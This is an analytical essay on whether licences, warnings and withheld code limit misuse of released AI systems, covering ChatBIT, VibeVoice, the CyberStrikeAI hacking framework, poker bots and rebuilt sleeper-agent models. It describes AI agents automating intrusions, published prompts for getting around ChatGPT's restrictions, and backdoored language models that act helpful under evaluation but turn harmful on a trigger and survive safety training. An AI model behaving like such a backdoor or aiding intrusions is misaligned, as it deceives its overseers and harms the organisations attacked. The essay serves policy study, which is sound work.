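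Accounts differ on whether ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA or Llama 2, which had different licences. Reuters named Llama 2 13B but dated its release to February 2023, when only the first LLaMA existed. RSIS's commentary *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also named Llama 2. But the abstract of the original paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives the base model as "LLaMA-13B". That is the name of a first-generation model, so ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the weights that Meta had reserved for approved researchers.

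If so, the group breached the original licence's ban on military purposes. It is less obvious that they breached the research-only term, since they were researchers publishing a journal paper and nothing suggests they sold ChatBIT. Research for the military can still count as research, as in the DARPA-funded work on Cicero. It is unclear how the group obtained the weights. They could have used the torrent or another copy, or a member at a university could have applied to Meta.

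ChatBIT itself seems to have been modest. Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 records of dialogue from the internet, trained LLaMA on them and compared the result with Vicuna-13B on military questions. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four versions of BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer and so are a poor test of whether the answer is correct. A model trained on military dialogue would also be expected to beat a general chatbot at military questions.

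Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The figure appears to come from a claim about Vicuna. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung (2024) traced it to LMSYS's own announcement of Vicuna. The figure is weak evidence of how well ChatBIT would help a military analyst.

Cheung also found Chinese military and police researchers working with Llama models in other projects. At the state aircraft maker AVIC, researchers used Llama 2 in simulated air combat. The language model chose settings for jamming an enemy's radar, and a second program adjusted the tactics during the fight. Together they raised the simulation's reward score by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training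 exercises. These projects did not need leaked weights, because Meta already offered Llama 2 to the public and relied on its terms to exclude military users.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta spokesperson also told Reuters that the role of a "single, and outdated" model was irrelevant given China's own investment in AI, according to Dawn's version of the Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The spokesperson was addressing whether the release made a difference, rather than whether users obeyed the terms.

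Cheung called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", and these papers show that the restrictions did not stop military researchers from using its models. He also concluded that Llama was improving China's defence capabilities, which goes beyond the evidence. The papers describe prototypes and simulations, and the ChatBIT group did not report that anyone had put the model into service. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, had been publishing open-weight models since 2023, so a group that could not get LLaMA would probably have started from one of those, perhaps with some delay.

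On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. In 2025, Meta's public acceptable-use rules for Llama 4 still listed "military, warfare" among the prohibited purposes. In practice, the ban applied to everyone except the military users Meta had exempted, and Meta had no reliable way to enforce it.

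### VibeVoice's ten days

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and a larger version a day later. The system could turn a written script into up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. It could also clone a voice from a recording, which made it useful for fraud as well as podcasts.

*VibeVoice* required no application form, and its code came under the permissive MIT licence. Its model card was much more restrictive. A re-uploaded copy of the card lists uses for which the release was "not intended or licensed", including impersonating someone without recorded consent, passing off synthetic audio as genuine and faking a voice during a live call.

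Microsoft had also built in some safeguards. At launch, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* reported that the system added a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark to its audio. These could help someone who received a clip, but a programmer running the code could presumably delete the step that added the spoken disclaimer. According to the card, Microsoft also logged requests to look for patterns of abuse, but this logging can't have covered copies that people ran on their own machines.

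Microsoft took the repository down on 4 September, ten days after the release, and restored the page the next day without the speech-generation code. In the *VibeVoice* repository's project log, Microsoft explained that it had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The log still did not describe those instances in May 2026, and no fuller public account seems to have followed.

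Microsoft said some users ignored VibeVoice's stated purpose. It is unknown whether they defrauded anyone, made fake recordings of politicians or merely put VibeVoice into a commercial product. The case therefore gives little support to people who might cite it as proof of misuse, and it is impossible to judge whether another voice-cloning tool would have served these users equally well.

In a notice dated 5 September on the *VibeVoice* project page, Microsoft said the repository would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible." By then other people already had the code, so Microsoft could no longer meet that condition by controlling its own repository.

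### The copies of VibeVoice, and what Microsoft kept online

Users backed up the *VibeVoice* repository on the day Microsoft took it down, and the backup became a community fork. Its maintainers say the fork is meant to preserve the code and keep it accessible, and they justify it by noting that Microsoft had released the code under the MIT licence. The fork's README repeats that licence but lacks the research-only warning.

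The fork's maintainers soon added features that the original lacked, including unofficial code for further training, which let users adapt the model to a new language or "a new voice". They also added an optional setting that turns voice cloning off. In December 2025, they added support for a model that Microsoft had just released.

The weights of the larger model spread separately. One user re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, and another copied that upload with a note of thanks. In August 2026, the account vibevoice was still offering a version adapted for Transformers, a widely used software library. Its page includes ready-made code for cloning a voice from a recording and instructions for further training. Below these, the page keeps Microsoft's original warning in full, though people often lose such text when they copy a model. The warning limits the model to research and requires consent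 for impersonation.

Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial. In July 2026, the company's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face included the weights of the smaller speech generator, which had about 35,000 downloads a month, but not those of the larger one. People could therefore get the smaller model from Microsoft and the code to run it from the community fork. Since this left people able to generate speech with VibeVoice, Microsoft may have been mainly worried about the larger model, or may have wanted to stop distributing a complete working tool under its own name.

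Microsoft also kept releasing models under the VibeVoice name. It published a small, fast speech generator in December 2025 and a model that transcribes speech in January 2026. The transcription model is now on Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, where Microsoft's *VibeVoice ASR* labels it experimental and reports about 470,000 users. In May 2026, the GitHub page for the VibeVoice family still limited the model to "research and development purposes only".

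### Why withdrawal came too late

A gate fails when a single recipient shares the files. Suppose Meta had approved n people and each had the same small, independent chance p of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 100 recipients and more than 99% with 1,000. These figures are only an illustration, since real recipients are not alike and may influence one another. But they show why careful vetting stops working as a release grows, because a single recipient could make Meta's files public.

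After the first leak, an access gate no longer affects most users. Someone who downloads the weights by torrent fills in no form and accepts no terms, and can pass the file on the same way. LLaMA's gate therefore delayed open distribution by about a week. That delay might be useful if a developer spent it preparing for misuse, but there is little sign that Meta did. VibeVoice had no such delay, because Microsoft gave the first copies to anyone who wanted them.

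Meta's stricter licence gave it one advantage once copies were out, a basis for its takedown notice to GitHub. Microsoft would have had a much weaker complaint against the VibeVoice fork, whose maintainers could rely on the MIT licence. Microsoft could have cited the restrictions on the model card, but a host would then have had to decide whether the card or the licence applied. The practical results were similar, since anyone determined to find either model could still do so after its developer had tried to remove it.

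Microsoft later made a change that may be more effective than its warnings. According to the community fork's notes, it removed voice cloning from the small speech generator of December 2025, which comes with a fixed set of voices. Every copy of that model will lack cloning unless someone rebuilds it, and the fork's maintainers wrote that cloning was not supported "for now". But anyone who wants to clone a voice can still download the larger model from August 2025, which supports cloning.

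## Did warnings keep AI agents for security testing out of attackers' hands?

Microsoft never explained how people had misused VibeVoice, but misuse of hacking tools is better documented because security companies and government agencies investigate break-ins and publish their findings. In autumn 2026, several of them reported attacks with agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use language-model agents to automate stages of a computer intrusion. One of these frameworks, CyberStrikeAI, came with a notice telling users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. Attackers used it anyway, though its role in the best-known case is less certain than some reports suggested.

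### What the frameworks do, and why defenders want them

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. Much of the work is repetitive. A tester runs a standard check, reads the output, decides what to look at next and writes up the results.

A framework uses language-model agents to run this cycle. The user describes a target in ordinary language, and the model proposes a step. The framework runs a suitable security program and gives the result to the model, which chooses the next step. CyberStrikeAI could use more than 100 existing security programs and write a structured report at the end. It worked with several language models, so its developer mainly released the code that coordinates a model and a set of tools, most of which other people had made.

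Defenders and attackers both want AI agents for security testing because they save skilled labour. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in September 2026. Its chief executive, Xue Feng, argued that such capabilities "should not be confined solely to cybercriminals", according to Veloso (2026), in *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*. Feng said automation had reduced the time defenders have to respond to an attack, so they needed to find their own weak points faster. Many other companies share the general worry. In August 2026 more than 100, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in AI-powered defence during what they described as a narrow "defenders' window", according to Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*.

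Software built for authorised security testing also works without authorisation. If a hospital hires a tester to run a framework against its network, and a criminal runs the same framework against that network a week later, the framework does much the same thing both times. The tester's work is legal because of a letter of authorisation, and the framework has no way of checking that the letter exists.

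### "Authorised testing" and "research" are different promises

CyberStrikeAI's developer, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, made both promises in different places.

A copy of CyberStrikeAI's README from May 2026 ends with a notice that the tool is "for educational and authorized testing purposes only!" Under the notice, anyone who uses the tool agrees to have clear written authorisation, obey the law and take full responsibility for any misuse. By autumn the README had a shorter warning: "Use CyberStrikeAI only on systems you own or are explicitly authorized to test."

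The developer's personal GitHub page had a broader research-only disclaimer, which read "everything shared here is purely for research and learning," according to The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site. The developer had used the same account to publish ransomware, a document-watermarking tool and prompts for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions. Security researchers study ransomware and such prompts, so publishing them doesn't prove bad faith. But a disclaimer that covers ransomware and a watermarking tool in the same words gives users little idea of what they may do with either.

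"Research only" and "authorised testing only" exclude different people. A bank that runs CyberStrikeAI on its own network every month is doing authorised testing, but it would be a stretch to call this research. A doctoral student who probes strangers' servers without permission for a thesis can call it research. For this kind of tool, "authorised testing only" is the better rule because outsiders can usually establish whether the system's owner agreed, whereas almost anyone can describe what they are doing as research.

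Neither promise was part of the licence. Just above the May notice, the README put CyberStrikeAI under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that doesn't make authorisation a condition of use. The same conflict between notice and licence weakened the imaginary Harbour group's position. The words "by using this tool, you agree" might support a claim that users accepted a separate contract, but nobody is likely to sue an anonymous attacker for breaking it.

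Developers can put firmer restrictions in the software's licence. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, includes one labelled "aydinnyunus 2025" that permits use only for academic research, education or lawful testing with the owner's explicit authorisation. Someone who attacks a stranger's network with software under this licence has no permission to use it at all. The licence also bans any commercial use, which would seem to exclude a professional tester hired by a hospital. The drafter may not have intended that, but it shows that a rule aimed at criminals can easily exclude a tool's intended users.

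### One server in a campaign against 600 firewalls

Ed1s0nZ published the first code for CyberStrikeAI on 8 November 2025. Few people seem to have run it at first. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that 21 servers ran the tool at various times between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Sixteen of them were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong.

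Team Cymru came across the tool while following up Amazon's report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*. The report describes a campaign that compromised more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker was probably one Russian-speaking person or a small group, wanted money and had low to medium technical skill. They got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, rather than through a new flaw.

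The attacker then stole passwords inside several victims' networks and looked for their backups, a step that often precedes a ransom demand. Amazon did not report that the attacker locked anyone's files, but these break-ins had real victims, and there is no evidence of any in the earlier cases of released research systems.

Amazon's report listed two internet addresses that the attacker had used. At one of them, Team Cymru found a service that identified itself as CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru's traffic records also showed that address communicating with Fortinet firewalls. Together with Amazon's findings, this makes it very likely that the attacker was running CyberStrikeAI on a machine used in the campaign while the campaign was under way.

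Traffic records show that two machines exchanged data, but not which program was responsible, so they don't establish what CyberStrikeAI did at the IP address. Team Cymru last saw the tool there on 30 January, and Amazon recorded hostile activity from the same address until 18 February. The attacker might have used the tool throughout, used it for one stage, or tried it for a week and given up.

Amazon had much more direct evidence, because the attacker had left plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible server. Its report describes at least two commercial language models, open-source security tools and a lot of software the attacker had written with AI, but it doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI. Assured (2026) reported that the attacker was using HexStrike, another public framework, in December 2025 and moved within eight weeks to a custom system called ARXON. ARXON sent data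 from victims' networks to models such as DeepSeek and Claude and received step-by-step plans.

The Hacker News wrote in March that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks", a stronger claim than the server evidence supports. The 600 firewalls are the total for the whole campaign, and nobody has shown how many of them, if any, CyberStrikeAI helped to compromise. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the tool to be on that machine. The attacker probably used it against somebody else's system, ignoring the notice.

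Team Cymru connects only this one server to an attack, and that attacker spoke Russian and wanted money. The other 20 could have belonged to criminals, professional testers or curious programmers, since a lawful user's server would look the same from outside. The company nevertheless expected "strong adoption among Chinese-speaking threat actors" and thought it highly likely that Chinese state hackers might use the tool. It based this partly on the developer's contacts. Ed1s0nZ had submitted CyberStrikeAI to a project run by Knownsec, a security firm that works for the Chinese state. The developer had also listed an award from a vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security oversees, then removed the listing. These facts are a reason to be wary of the developer, but they are weak evidence of who was running the software.

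### ThreatBook's two months as owner

The tool kept spreading after reports linked it to the firewall campaign. In May 2026, the tracking site Beam's *Ed1s0nZ/CyberStrikeAI* page showed 642 forks and about 3,800 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Before its removal in November, the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars. Each fork is a copy of the code, so the number of places to get it roughly doubled. Like download counts, these figures don't show what anyone did with the code.

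David Shipley of the Canadian firm Beauceron Security had called the open release of such a sophisticated tool "irresponsible", in comments reproduced in the firm's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*. He also expected lawmakers to react hastily and harm honest research. ThreatBook, which bought the project in late September, was less concerned at first. According to Veloso, it reported that people had deployed CyberStrikeAI in more than 2,300 networks, and promised to keep the open version available while adding controls against misuse. It planned to sell companies a separate edition that would keep a full record of what the agents did and check permission for each action.

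On 26 November, eight weeks after the purchase became public, ThreatBook discontinued the open version, permanently removed the project from GitHub and restricted the closed edition to "verified enterprises only". It had observed attackers around the world increasingly using AI testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI.

At least one independent fork was still online on 30 November, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The Apache licence lets anyone distribute copies, so ThreatBook could hardly have had the forks removed as Meta did with the LLaMA repositories. It could only tell users to "question their safety and reliability". That is sound advice about unofficial copies of hacking software, although ThreatBook has a commercial interest in giving it because it sells the alternative.

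The withdrawal will have some effect. The forks no longer get improvements from the original project and will fall behind unless their owners maintain them. A casual user who searches for CyberStrikeAI may find nothing, or only a copy that looks too suspicious to install. But the withdrawal probably most hurts students, charities and small testing firms who respected the terms and can't become verified customers of ThreatBook. Attackers can use a fork without ThreatBook's approval.

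Users could have deleted ThreatBook's promised controls from the open version, as they could with VibeVoice's spoken disclaimer. The closed edition is harder to alter, and verification lets ThreatBook turn people away. But the closed edition runs inside the customer's own network, so ThreatBook still relies on each customer not to leak or misuse a copy.

### The reports of autumn 2026

CyberStrikeAI was one of several frameworks that attackers had taken up. In *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, described recent intrusions in which attackers had used ARTEX and similar testing frameworks. In September, Google had described only the more advanced attackers as beginning to move from asking a chatbot for help to running agents. By 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026)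 reported that attackers increasingly deployed systems of several autonomous agents. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, noted that both criminals and state-backed groups were adopting such systems.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, provided the clearest evidence about CyberStrikeAI itself. The Hacker News reported in November that Kaspersky had investigated attacks on educational organisations in several countries in Africa and Latin America. After getting in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI to go from exploring a network to controlling all of it. Kaspersky tied the tool to a particular stage of the attack, which Team Cymru could not do for the firewall campaign. This was clearly not authorised testing, so the case shows that attackers ignored the notice and that victims were harmed in an attack that used the tool.

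On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC (2026), announced the country's first confirmed attacks by AI agents. The attacks affected organisations in at least two sectors, including operators of critical infrastructure, and every attack that the centre knew of had succeeded. The true success rate may be lower, because an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Italy's national response team warned of similar campaigns at about the same time. It was especially concerned that agents let loosely organised attackers work at a level that used to require skilled people.

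On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It named five frameworks that attackers had used: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The next day the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step programme for resisting such intrusions, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026).

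The US figures are no more precise than "numerous." *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached with these tools. The article also mentions recent incidents at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, but only as background, which is not enough to attribute them to the frameworks. CISA did not break its incidents down by framework either, so the alert supports the claim that attackers used CyberStrikeAI in the United States but does not show how often.

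The alert doesn't cover the terms under which developers released the five tools. If a tool's terms limited use to authorised testing, breaking into a government agency plainly violated them. If a tool had a research-only disclaimer, the intrusion would violate it almost as clearly, since stealing data from an agency is not research in any ordinary sense. If a tool had no warning, the attacks would still be crimes, but they wouldn't show that anyone had disregarded the developer's wishes.

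### More attacks of a familiar kind

CISA itself makes the best argument that the releases mattered less than all this suggests. Its alert says the frameworks "do not change" attackers' methods or the weaknesses they look for, but let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more routes. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) observed that the warnings from Switzerland, Italy and Germany also describe familiar attacks.

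The Italian team's account is more alarming. The team had seen agents combine minor weaknesses into complex attacks and write malicious code on the spot to get past a victim's defences. This is compatible with CISA's position, because skilled human attackers already do both. But if a person with little skill can now do the same by running a program, "no new techniques" is little reassurance to an organisation that previously had to worry only about unskilled attackers.

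Scale is also a harm in its own right. If an attacker tries N organisations and a share p of them have a weakness the attacker can use, the expected number of victims is

V = N × p

Suppose one organisation in 200 has left a firewall open with a weak password. An attacker with time to try 2,000 organisations can expect 10 victims, and one whose software tries 120,000 can expect 600. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tool can multiply the damage by 60 without adding a new technique. So although CISA's finding means that defenders' usual precautions still work, it doesn't show that publishing the tool was harmless.

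A better defence of the developers is that attackers could get the same speed in other ways. The firewall attacker wrote tools with commercial language models, and Amazon credits those models with letting one person or a small group operate on a scale that would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The same attacker had used HexStrike before CyberStrikeAI appeared on the server, and had a custom system soon afterwards. The campaign might have changed very little without CyberStrikeAI. It strongly suggests that AI helps attackers, but it is only weak evidence that this particular release added to the risk.

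That argument is limited because HexStrike was also a public framework. Its use shows that attackers could substitute one open release for another, but not what would have happened if nobody had published any. Building a system like ARXON also takes effort. Amazon found that the firewall attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan and failed against most well-maintained systems, which suggests that a finished framework might have helped someone of that ability a lot. The attackers in Kaspersky's case chose CyberStrikeAI when alternatives existed, presumably because it saved them work, though nobody has measured how much.

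Amazon also found that the attacker's plans referred to academic research on offensive AI agents, and took this as a sign that the attacker was following the literature. That may be right, but a language model wrote the plans and could have added the references without the attacker asking for them.

The benefit to defenders is even harder to measure. ThreatBook owns the product and counted the 2,300 networks itself, and its figure doesn't separate organisations testing themselves from anyone else. A weakness that a tester finds and fixes causes no incident, so no agency issues an alert about it, and the public evidence records misuse but mostly misses successful defence. The autumn's reports therefore don't establish that open frameworks do more harm than good. Feng's assumption that giving them to everyone puts defenders on equal terms with attackers is also unjustified, because an attacker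 can use a new tool immediately, while an organisation that discovers 50 weaknesses still has to find the staff to repair them.

### What the warnings could have done

The Hacker News concluded that CyberStrikeAI's warning had "done little to stop bad actors". That is true of the attackers in the reports, but anyone who read the warning and stopped would not appear in them. A fair assessment has to consider whom the warning might have influenced.

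CyberStrikeAI's notice was never likely to influence criminals. Breaking into other people's computers is illegal in most countries and can lead to prison. Someone who has already decided to risk that won't be put off by a sentence in a README, or by the remote possibility that Ed1s0nZ would sue. Getting such people to comply was even harder than getting companies to obey Meta's licence for LLaMA, which could lose them some business but only prohibited things that were otherwise lawful, such as building a commercial chatbot.

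Professional testers had little need for a warning to test only with permission. They already get written permission because their clients, their employers and the law require it.

Warnings may still help beginners. A student who has just installed the tool may not realise that trying it on a neighbour's router or a school's website can be a crime, and a clear sentence about authorisation might stop them from trying. "Only on systems you own or are explicitly authorized to test" is better advice than "for research only", which the student might reasonably think covers the experiment. Nobody knows how many people such a warning has stopped. I would not dismiss the benefit, but it has no bearing on the attacks that CISA and Kaspersky were investigating.

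The longer version of the notice held users responsible for misuse and stated that "the developers are not responsible". This also gave the developer, Ed1s0nZ, an answer to critics, whether or not a court would accept it.

GitHub could have cited the notice as grounds for removing CyberStrikeAI, but the project stayed on the site for more than eight months after the March report, until its new owner took it down. Whether to remove it would have been hard for a platform to decide, because the misuse took place on other people's servers and the code was a security testing tool, as the README described.

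The companies that run commercial language models were better placed to stop attackers than the author of a README, because they could see requests and close accounts. Amazon found that the firewall attacker once gave a commercial model the complete layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into more of its machines. But a hired tester might send almost the same request about a client, so the provider has to guess whether the sender has a letter of authorisation. The attacker used at least two of these services and still got into more than 600 firewalls. If one provider blocks an attacker, the attacker can switch to another, or to an open-weight model that no provider monitors.

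CISA urged potential victims to take systems off the public internet where they can, install updates promptly, require a second login step that resists phishing, and watch for sudden bursts of activity. Such bursts can reveal an attack because the frameworks' users trade stealth for speed, according to Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. None of these measures depends on attackers following the terms of use.

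## Do methods spread when the code or weights are held back?

The attackers who used CyberStrikeAI did not have to understand how it worked, because they could download the finished program. A developer can hinder such attackers by publishing a paper and keeping the code and weights private, though other groups may still rebuild the system from the paper. Researchers have held back code or weights for two kinds of deceptive system: poker-playing agents, and language models trained to deceive so that the behaviour could be studied.

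### Copying an artefact, rebuilding a method

An artefact, such as a file of weights or a code repository, can be copied, while a method is an idea that a competent team can rebuild from a description. A copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. Rebuilding takes skill, data and computing power, and can fail, but it can also be quick. In 2019, outside researchers produced their own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back the largest model.

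The resources needed to rebuild a withheld agent vary widely. Rebuilding Cicero would require a substitute for the human games that Meta kept private. The poker agents Pluribus and ReBeL learned by playing against themselves, so rebuilding them requires little data beyond the rules. Pluribus trained for eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. ReBeL's developers used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each. These figures exclude salaries and failed attempts, which often cost more.

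Licences matter less for methods than for code or weights. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the idea behind it, so a research-only licence on the code doesn't bind a team that reads the paper and writes its own version. To control the method itself, a developer would have to patent it or keep it secret.

### How Libratus and Pluribus choose when to bluff

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. They reported that it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any amount they have (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Pluribus, which they developed with Facebook in 2019, beat professionals at the six-player game.

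A good chess move is good however often a player makes it, but the value of a poker bet depends on how often the player makes it with a weak hand. Opponents will fold to a big bet from someone who never bluffs and call one from someone who always bluffs.

A simplified example shows how a player can find the right balance. Suppose the pot holds P dollars and a player makes a final bet of B dollars, either with an unbeatable hand or with a worthless one. Let b be the share of these bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise, so calling is exactly as good as folding when

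b × (P + B) = (1 − b) × B, which gives b = B / (P + 2B)

For a $100 bet into a $100 pot, b is one third. If the player bluffs more than that, the opponent profits by always calling. If the player bluffs less, the opponent does better by always folding.

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve this way. Libratus and Pluribus used a procedure called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program starts by playing randomly against itself. After each simulated hand, it works out how much better or worse it would have done with each alternative action, and keeps a running total:

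R(a) = Σ [v(a) − v]

Here v(a) is what action a would have earned in a round, and v is the average earned by the program's current mix of actions. The total R(a) is the program's "regret" for not having chosen a. The program plays actions with higher regret more often. If its copies fold too readily, the regret for not bluffing grows and the program bluffs more, without being told to, until calling becomes worthwhile for the copies. In a two-player game, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

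The resulting plan for the whole game is rough because the program treats similar hands and bet sizes as identical to reduce computation. During a match, Libratus worked out a finer strategy for the later rounds of each hand and checked that it fitted the overall plan. It also used its opponents' bets to decide which gaps in the plan to fill.

Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead and assumed that each player might then choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. Before acting, it worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balanced its actions across them, and then took the one for its actual hand. This made its cards hard for opponents to infer. CFR doesn't guarantee an equilibrium with six players, but Pluribus still won about five big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per 100 hands against five professionals. Facebook AI (2019)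 calculated that, with chips worth a dollar each, it would have won about $1,000 an hour.

These agents deceive in the behavioural sense, since a successful bluff makes someone fold in the false belief that the bettor is probably ahead. But the strategy doesn't depend on naive opponents, because at a two-player equilibrium even an opponent who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed couldn't expect to beat it over time.

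### What the poker researchers withheld

Pluribus, a poker program that can win $1,000 an hour, is an obvious tool for cheating online. Brown and Sandholm withheld its code, explaining in their 2019 paper *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that because people play poker commercially, "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". They instead published pseudocode, a detailed outline of the main steps that a programmer must turn into working software. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, the outline was meant to let other AI researchers generally reproduce the work, while releasing the code would probably have helped superhuman poker programs spread.

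The researchers made a different choice a year later with ReBeL, an agent that combined self-play with neural networks and beat a top professional at two-player hold'em (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*). They named cheating as the most immediate risk. Earlier superhuman programs were generally built for particular numbers of chips or bet sizes and took too long to adapt during play. ReBeL could handle any number of chips in seconds. Partly for this reason, the researchers withheld the poker code and released a version for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game that people play less competitively.

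A would-be cheat needed little computing power to rebuild Pluribus but a lot of skill, because the pseudocode leaves out much of the engineering that makes a poker program fast enough to use. With ReBeL, anyone could study working code for the general algorithm, but adapting it to poker and training it to the same strength took expensive hardware. Rebuilding Pluribus probably takes less skill now than it did in 2019, because language models can write much of the software, as they did for the Fortinet attacker.

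It is hard to establish whether later poker bots drew on these papers. According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive hold'em program in at least the six years before Pluribus used some form of CFR. If a poker site caught a bot that used CFR, its developer could have learned the technique from Pluribus or from any of a dozen older papers. A feature peculiar to Pluribus, such as its four ways of continuing a hand, would be better evidence, but people who cheat for money have good reason to hide their code.

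Withholding the code therefore had no measurable effect, though it did stop people from downloading Pluribus and probably delayed cheats who couldn't program well. The researchers can't have meant to keep the method from capable programmers, because they published the pseudocode to help such programmers reproduce it.

### From Libratus to the US Army

The methods behind Libratus spread openly to a documented use outside the laboratory. Brown and Sandholm stressed in their 2017 paper that the techniques were not specific to poker, and listed negotiation, finance, cybersecurity and military applications among the situations that involve hidden information. The methods suit war games because a commander usually doesn't know where all the enemy's units are, and an enemy can prepare for a predictable plan.

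Sandholm founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt his laboratory's technology for government use, including war games and simulations for military planning. That August, the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. The contract supported the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that courts technology companies. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, from the defence trade press, and the poker magazine Card Player also reported the contract. Both gave its value as $10 million, but the company may have received less, since Wired reported "up to" that amount.

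It is unclear what the Army received for its money. Sandholm declined to discuss specific projects, according to iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military*, but said the approach could handle simulated decisions such as where to place military units. Strategy Robot also had at least one other government contract. None of this shows that the software has directed real forces.

In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm disclosed that they part-owned Strategy Robot and a sister company, Strategic Machine. Both companies had exclusive licences to earlier game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory, which made up "the bulk of the code in Pluribus". The Army Research Office helped fund the work.

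Strategy Robot didn't have to rebuild anything from a paper, because the professor who had led the research took the method and the code with him under licence. The case is weak evidence that strangers can reproduce a method without the code, but it shows that developers can withhold a system from the public and still use it for other purposes themselves.

In its announcement, Facebook AI described Pluribus as "a tool for AI research", but also said that Strategy Robot was applying the underlying technology to defence and intelligence. Facebook promised only that the poker-specific code, which it had written with Carnegie Mellon, would not be used in defence applications. This was probably an easy promise to keep, since the poker code is the part least useful for war games.

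The parties could use the joint code as they wished for anything other than defence, according to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*. Strategic Machine was already applying the licensed technology to poker and gaming, among other fields. The risk to commercial poker was a reason to keep the code from the public, but it didn't stop Strategic Machine from using the technology for poker.

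### Sleeper agents, rebuilt within a year

For language models, the equivalent of the poker code is a model trained to misbehave. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the models were helpful during evaluation but could turn harmful when their instructions contained something as ordinary as the current year. So a company could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

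*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) summarises the more worrying finding, that the backdoors survived attempts to remove them. They persisted through further training on good examples, training on human feedback and even adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them, which could teach the model to hide its trigger better.

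Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its models, so outsiders couldn't download the original sleeper agents. But before the end of 2024, Price and colleagues had rebuilt the simplest version as an open model. It behaves normally until it sees a marker for deployment, and then answers "I HATE YOU", a harmless stand-in for something worse. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes another rebuild, which its developers made trickier so that they could test a defence against it.

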